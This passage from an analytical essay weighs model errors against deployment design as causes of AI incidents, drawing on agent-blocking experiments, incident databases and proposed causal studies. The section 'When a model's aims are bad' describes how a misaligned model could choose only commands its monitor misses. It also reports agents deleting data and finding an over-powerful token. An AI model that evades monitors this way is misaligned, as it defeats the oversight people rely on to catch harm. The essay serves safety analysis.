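On the digital tasks, blocking made all four models safer, while optional advice made two of them less safe. But in a second set of tests, on household tasks, blocking helped only Gemini, whose share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33%. That share fell for the other three models, from 28% to 21% in GLM's case. Blocking also multiplied the amount of text the models processed on the digital tasks by 6.3.

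Zhao and colleagues then corrupted the predictions to test whether their content mattered. When they completely inverted the predictions, Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, but its task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that can do very little has few chances to break rules, so some of the benefit of blocking may come from obstructing the agent rather than from predicting harm. A company that looked only at the safety score would miss the drop in task completion.

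In the main tests, the same model proposed the actions and predicted their consequences, so it could have made the same mistake twice. Pairing Qwen with a different predictor did not remove the trade-off between safety and task completion, so shared mistakes don't fully explain it. The predictions were also less reliable for later steps than for the next one. Replit's read-only copy avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on predictions, as would the automatic position limit that Knight Capital lacked.

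### When a model's aims are bad

The agents at Replit and PocketOS made mistakes, and nothing suggests they meant harm. The best argument that the model itself matters is about a different kind of failure, in which a capable model pursues aims that its developer and users would reject.

Suppose a monitor stops 95% of the harmful commands that agents write by accident. Accidental commands aren't chosen to evade the monitor, so about 5% get through. A model acting to cause harm could choose only commands from that 5% if it could predict well enough what the monitor would miss. Its propagation probability would be close to one, even with the same monitor. Zillow had a similar problem because homeowners could choose which of its offers to accept.

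The argument that incidents stem from deployment design depends on checks that fail independently of the system they check. The protective circuits in the Therac-20, a radiation therapy machine, worked because a software bug could not adapt to them. A capable AI model might adapt to its checks, and then its aims would affect both how often it fails and how likely a failure is to become an incident. If a monitor blocked few of the model's commands, that would not be very reassuring either, because the model might be attempting only what the monitor misses.

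Some limits, however, don't depend on recognising harm. For example, an agent cannot delete data through a read-only copy, whatever its goal. This is a strong reason to prefer such limits, but they work only if the owner knows everything the agent can reach. Crane did not know what his token could do, and an agent with no apparent bad intent found the token while trying to fix a login problem. Restricting access further also makes an agent less useful, because a company that wants it to repair live systems has to let it change them.

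In most of the earlier cases, a better model would have caused less harm. A more capable agent would probably make fewer mistakes like the one at PocketOS, but it could do more damage if its aims were bad.

Even if a model had bad aims, correct output would be enough to prevent the harm, since the model would never issue a harmful command. A working check might also be enough, but it would have to stop commands the model chose in order to get past it. A company can't show that a check does this by counting the ordinary mistakes it catches.

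## What counts of AI incidents show about causes

The accidents described so far are unusually well documented, so they may not be typical. Counting causes across many incidents could help, and one count seems to favour the model explanation. In October 2025 Hoffmann coded 200 random entries from the AI Incident Database and linked 89 of them to AI failures, more than to any other cause.

### Six ways to cause harm

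Hoffmann, a researcher at Georgetown University, studied more than 200 incidents to work out how AI causes harm. She arrived at six mechanisms and then tested them on the random sample.

| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds a system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images |
| Misuse | A user does harm with a system meant for something else | Criminals writing malware with ChatGPT |
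| Attack | Someone hacks or tricks the system | Prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards |
| AI failure | The system makes an error, malfunctions, gets worse or gives biased output | Wrongful arrests after a false face match |
| Failure of human oversight | A supervisor misses a problem or doesn't overrule the system | Drivers who stop watching a partly automated car |
| Integration harm | A working system has bad side effects where it is used | Starbucks scheduling software that gave staff unpredictable hours |

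The 89 entries are 44.5% of the sample, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. An entry can have several mechanisms, so the other 111 were not all the fault of people or institutions. In 48 entries, Hoffmann couldn't tell harm by design from misuse because the reports contained too little information about the system. A more accurate model would not prevent most of these incidents, since the user wanted the harmful output.

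Her category of AI failure is also broader than model error. One of her examples is software that Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care disabled people should get. It handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy incorrectly, so it miscalculated care for more than 19% of the people in the programme. People complained, but neither the state agency nor the supplier found the mistake until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. Correct software would have prevented the cuts to people's care, and a complaints process in which somebody checked the calculation might have prevented them too.

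Hoffmann takes the 89 entries as a sign that organisations keep deploying AI for tasks it can't yet do reliably. Such failures could be blamed on the model, which can't do the task reliably, or on deployment, because the organisation chose the task. But she concludes that work on models alone would neglect oversight failures and integration harms. For instance, Chicago's gunshot detection system sent police out about 70 times a day, and officers then reached emergency callers more slowly. Even correct alerts would have taken officers away from other calls.

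### When a system has the wrong traits

A much higher figure comes from De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*. They attribute 83% of workplace incidents to "misaligned" AI, by which they mean a system whose traits differ from those that workers want. They reached this figure in four steps:

1. The language model GPT-5 classified 1,256 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found 286 that had happened at work.
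2. It matched 214 of these to specific tasks, such as analysing legal research or preparing reports on employees. The tasks came from a list of 171.
3. In a survey, 202 workers and 197 developers rated which traits an AI should have for tasks in their field. The traits came in 12 opposing pairs, such as imaginative or practical, and fast or explainable.
4. GPT-5 judged from news reports which traits the AI had shown, and whether the incident would still have happened if the AI had shown the opposite trait. If it would not, and workers preferred that opposite trait, the researchers counted misalignment as a cause.

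They counted 179 incidents this way, which is 84% of the 214 they could match to a task and 63% of all 286 workplace incidents. The 72 incidents they could not match involved no task on the list.

The researchers checked GPT-5 on samples of 100 incidents using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two coders agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. GPT-5 first scored 0.66 against the researchers. They then rewrote its instructions to fix the errors they had seen and retested it on the same 100 incidents, where it scored 0.85. It might do worse on incidents that had not shaped the instructions. In the last step it scored 0.90, but the researchers were marking whether they agreed with GPT-5's answers, and seeing those answers first may have swayed them. Coding the incidents without seeing GPT-5's answers would have been a harder test.

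A larger problem is that "misaligned" can describe either a model error or a flaw in deployment design, so the 83% figure doesn't support one explanation over the other. The most common mismatch, in 59% of the cases, was an AI that was too basic when workers wanted precision. In legal work, the AI was often too imaginative, which in practice meant that it invented court cases. Both sound like faults in the output. But the researchers also describe Amazon software that fired delivery drivers, mainly for lateness, with little human feedback. They call this software too fast and too definitive, which is a criticism of deployment design.

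De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues also trace 74% of the mismatched tasks to developers, although their own counts, 293 of 378, give 78%. They blamed developers whenever the developers in the survey preferred a trait that workers didn't want. But nothing suggests that these 197 developers built the systems in the incidents. The result shows that developers and workers want different things, and that developers give more weight to speed, but it doesn't show who caused any particular incident.

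The study also has no comparison group of workplace systems that never caused an incident. If 83% of those systems had the wrong traits too, the mismatch would not explain the incidents.

### What engineers record

Engineers' records are more detailed than news reports, but they cover different kinds of failure. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classified 156 severe incidents that occurred over three months on a Microsoft platform that runs AI models for customers. About 60% began in the inference engine, the software that runs a trained model and returns its output. Another 20% began in the infrastructure (for example, faulty machines), 16% in the model's configuration and 4% in operations.

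Most of these incidents were timeouts, crashes and error messages. Only about five of the 156 involved invalid output, and the researchers attributed those to configuration. Model errors could still be common, because a confident wrong answer wouldn't normally count as an outage. The researchers also recorded only one cause per incident. When there were several, they chose the one mentioned first in the incident summary, so the counts depend partly on how engineers wrote their summaries.

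*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) examines 150 failures in systems that combine several AI components. A typical system searches for documents, passes them to a language model and lets the model use other software.

| Where the failure began | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Searching for documents | 25.3% |
| Generating text | 20.7% |
| Using other software | 19.3% |
| Coordinating the components | 18.7% |
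| Passing data between components | 16.0% |

In one case, a scheduled job replaced the model that indexed a company's documents, but not the matching model that processed users' questions. The search began returning irrelevant documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers based on them for nine days, until a user complained. A better language model might have detected that the documents were irrelevant, but the obvious fix was to make the two search models match again.

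Only a fifth of the failures began with the text generator, but this is weaker evidence against blaming the model than it may seem. The sample included only systems with at least two interacting AI components, which guaranteed many opportunities for failure outside the language model.

They also ran an experiment, which is more useful here than their count. They built a test system with six components and deliberately introduced 23 faults, each 100 times with and without each of several checks. Checks on the quality of what passed between components caught 73% of the faults that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The experiment comes close to measuring the propagation probability directly, because the fault stays the same and only the check changes. However, the researchers used a single test system and chose both the faults and the checks, so a company may encounter faults that nobody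 thought to test.

### Failures that raise no alarm

A check can stop only the failures it detects. In *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), 19 of 36 public incidents set off no alert, and people discovered them through audits, manual reviews or complaints. Paul and Nandy found that in 51% of their incidents the system kept producing wrong output while appearing to work normally. Such failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for a crash. At Microsoft, by contrast, automatic monitoring detected 74% of the incidents, presumably because software can easily detect when a service stops responding.

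Five of the 19 silent incidents are failures of the monitoring itself, a category Bajaj defines as silent. Without that category, 14 of 31 incidents, or 45%, are silent. She also chose incidents with documented harm. A failure that sets off an alarm is more likely to be stopped before it hurts anyone, so the silent share of all failures may be lower.

One of her cases is Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, which reported false shortfalls that led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran post offices. Horizon was ordinary software, like Knight Capital's router, so the case provides no evidence of how often AI models are wrong.

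### One lawyer, several causes

In 2023 a New York lawyer filed a brief that cited six court cases invented by ChatGPT. The cause on record depends on who codes the incident:

| Scheme | What it would record |
|---|---|
| Hoffmann | An AI failure, and arguably a failure of human oversight |
| De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues | An AI that was too imaginative |
| Bajaj | A missing step to verify citations |
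| The two counterfactual questions | Both a wrong output and a missing check |

Only the third row has a label that a researcher gave this brief. The other labels come from applying each scheme's rules to it, though De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues coded similar incidents as too imaginative.

Bajaj argues that "the system design failed; the model behaved as models do." She and a second coder both recognised that the model had made up the cases, but they labelled the incident by its legal consequences. They agreed on all 20 incidents they both coded, including the ambiguous ones. This shows that two people can apply her rules consistently, but not that the rules identify the cause, since two coders told to label every invented citation a model error would agree just as often.

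Bajaj interprets the case of an Air Canada chatbot the same way. The chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's policy didn't allow, and a tribunal held the airline liable. She attributes the failure to the lack of any check against the actual policy, rather than to inaccuracy. A check would have helped, but so would a correct answer. Her argument works better as advice on what to fix than as an account of the cause, since even a model that invents one citation in a thousand will eventually mislead a lawyer who never looks them up.

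Even the same words can refer to different things in different studies. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, analysed 874 incidents from the same database that Hoffmann used. Their definition of "AI failure" includes weaknesses that malicious people exploit, some of which Hoffmann would count as attacks, so comparing their totals with hers would be a mistake.

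McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, notes that people disagree about how far technology or human factors caused the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. He expected such disagreements and designed the AI Incident Database so that different groups could add their own classifications to the same incidents. But according to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, nobody has applied any one of these classifications to the whole database. Researchers who want a total have to code the incidents themselves or use a sample.

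### What the database leaves out

McGregor modelled the AI Incident Database on aviation databases, which contain flight data and expert investigations. The AI database relies mostly on news reports, which seldom explain how a system worked. Its editors have asked companies for the missing details, but Richards and colleagues found that developers or deployers had responded to only 5.8% of new incidents since that effort began.

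News coverage also affects which incidents enter the database. Hoffmann expects it to contain too many attention-grabbing incidents and too few integration harms. Entries also vary in scale, from one fake video to software that miscalculated care for a fifth of the people in a state programme.

Researchers need the number of deployments to turn incident counts into rates, and they can't get it by coding incidents further. Suppose a database lists 90 incidents from fully automated systems and 10 from systems with human reviewers. If companies run 9,000 automated systems and 1,000 reviewed ones, both kinds have one incident per 100 systems. If they run 1,000 automated systems and 9,000 reviewed ones, automated systems have 81 times as many incidents per system. The database would look the same in both cases. Waymo's crash record is informative because the company publishes its mileage, which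 lets researchers calculate crashes per mile.

The database also contains few failures that a check stopped. Its definition includes near misses, but a clerk who corrects a bad credit score doesn't make the news. The propagation probability depends on these cases. If 30 errors at a lender did harm and reviewers stopped another 970, the probability was 3%. If reviewers stopped only 20, it was 60%. Airlines have confidential systems for reporting near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

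A database of harms leaves out failures that were stopped, so it is little help in judging the relative importance of models and checks. In Srivastava and Sah's formula, harm happens only when a system fails and nothing stops the failure. If they are right, every accidental harm in the database involved both a failure and the lack of an effective check. Someone looking for either wrong outputs or missing checks will therefore find them in almost every case. Hoffmann's 89 AI failures don't rule out the deployment thesis, just as a count of 89 missing checks wouldn't rule out the model explanation.

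Srivastava and Sah add that most classifications, including those in the AI Incident Database, omit how automated the system was. New reporting rules may help a little. The reporting framework of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, covers a system's autonomy and whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor. The European Commission's template begins with open questions such as "What is the likely cause?" and leaves definitive answers to later reports. But the EU's rules require reports only of serious harm, so they will not produce a count of near misses.

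### A study that could settle the question

Srivastava and Sah calculate that their proposed study of more than 500 incidents would have a 90% chance of detecting a threefold difference in harm between high and low automation, if one exists. To separate the failure rate from the propagation probability, researchers would also need companies' test results or their records of errors caught in time.

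A threefold difference could still have another explanation, such as highly automated companies being more reckless in general. A standard formula shows how strong a hidden factor of this kind would have to be:

3 + √(3 × 2) ≈ 5.4

To explain the whole difference, the hidden factor would have to be strongly associated with both high automation and harm, with a risk ratio of at least 5.4 for each. But the formula covers only hidden differences between the systems, not differences in reporting. If journalists were three times as likely to report an accident when the system was fully automated, that alone could produce the whole difference.

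Srivastava and Sah therefore suggest looking for natural experiments, in which something other than a company's own caution changes how much it automates. They name three methods:

- **Regression discontinuity.** Suppose a rule requires human review of loans above $10,000. Researchers could compare loans just above and just below that amount, which have the same model and similar applicants. The comparison fails if many people ask for $9,900 to avoid the review.
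- **Difference-in-differences.** Suppose one state requires human review and its harmful decisions fall from 40 to 22 per 10,000. In a neighbouring state without the rule, they fall from 40 to 34 over the same period. The second fall presumably reflects something else, such as better models, so the estimated effect of the review is 18 − 6 = 12 per 10,000.
- **Instrumental variables.** Researchers look for something that affects harm only by changing the level of automation. Srivastava and Sah suggest the arrival of cloud AI services in a region. This is doubtful, because such a service would probably also bring different models and so change the failure rate.

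The first method seems the most convincing, although its result would apply only to loans near the threshold.

All three methods test whether more automation leads to more harm. Even a clear yes wouldn't tell a company whether to spend its money on reviewers or on a better model. For that, researchers would have to vary both. Srivastava and Sah's example lender, which decides 1,000 applications a month, could randomly assign each one to the old or the new model, and to review or no review. If the new model halved the failure rate and the reviewers stopped half the errors, the lender would expect these harmful decisions per 1,000 applications:

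| | No reviewers | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 25.5 | 12.8 |
| New model | 12.8 | 6.4 |

About 6,500 applications, or six and a half months' worth, would give the lender a 90% chance of detecting each of these effects. The lender could then factor in the cost of each change to see which was the better purchase. If reviewers paid less attention once the model improved, the last figure would be higher than 6.4, though the lender would need many more applications to confirm this.

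Someone would also have to determine the right decision in each case without seeing the model's score or the reviewer's verdict. This is hardest for applicants the lender refused, because the lender never learns whether they would have repaid.

One lender's results wouldn't establish what causes incidents in hospitals or cars, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment in several fields. A hospital can't reasonably remove a safeguard from randomly chosen patients to measure the harm, but it could repeat the mammogram experiment during its radiologists' ordinary work, using old scans with known diagnoses.
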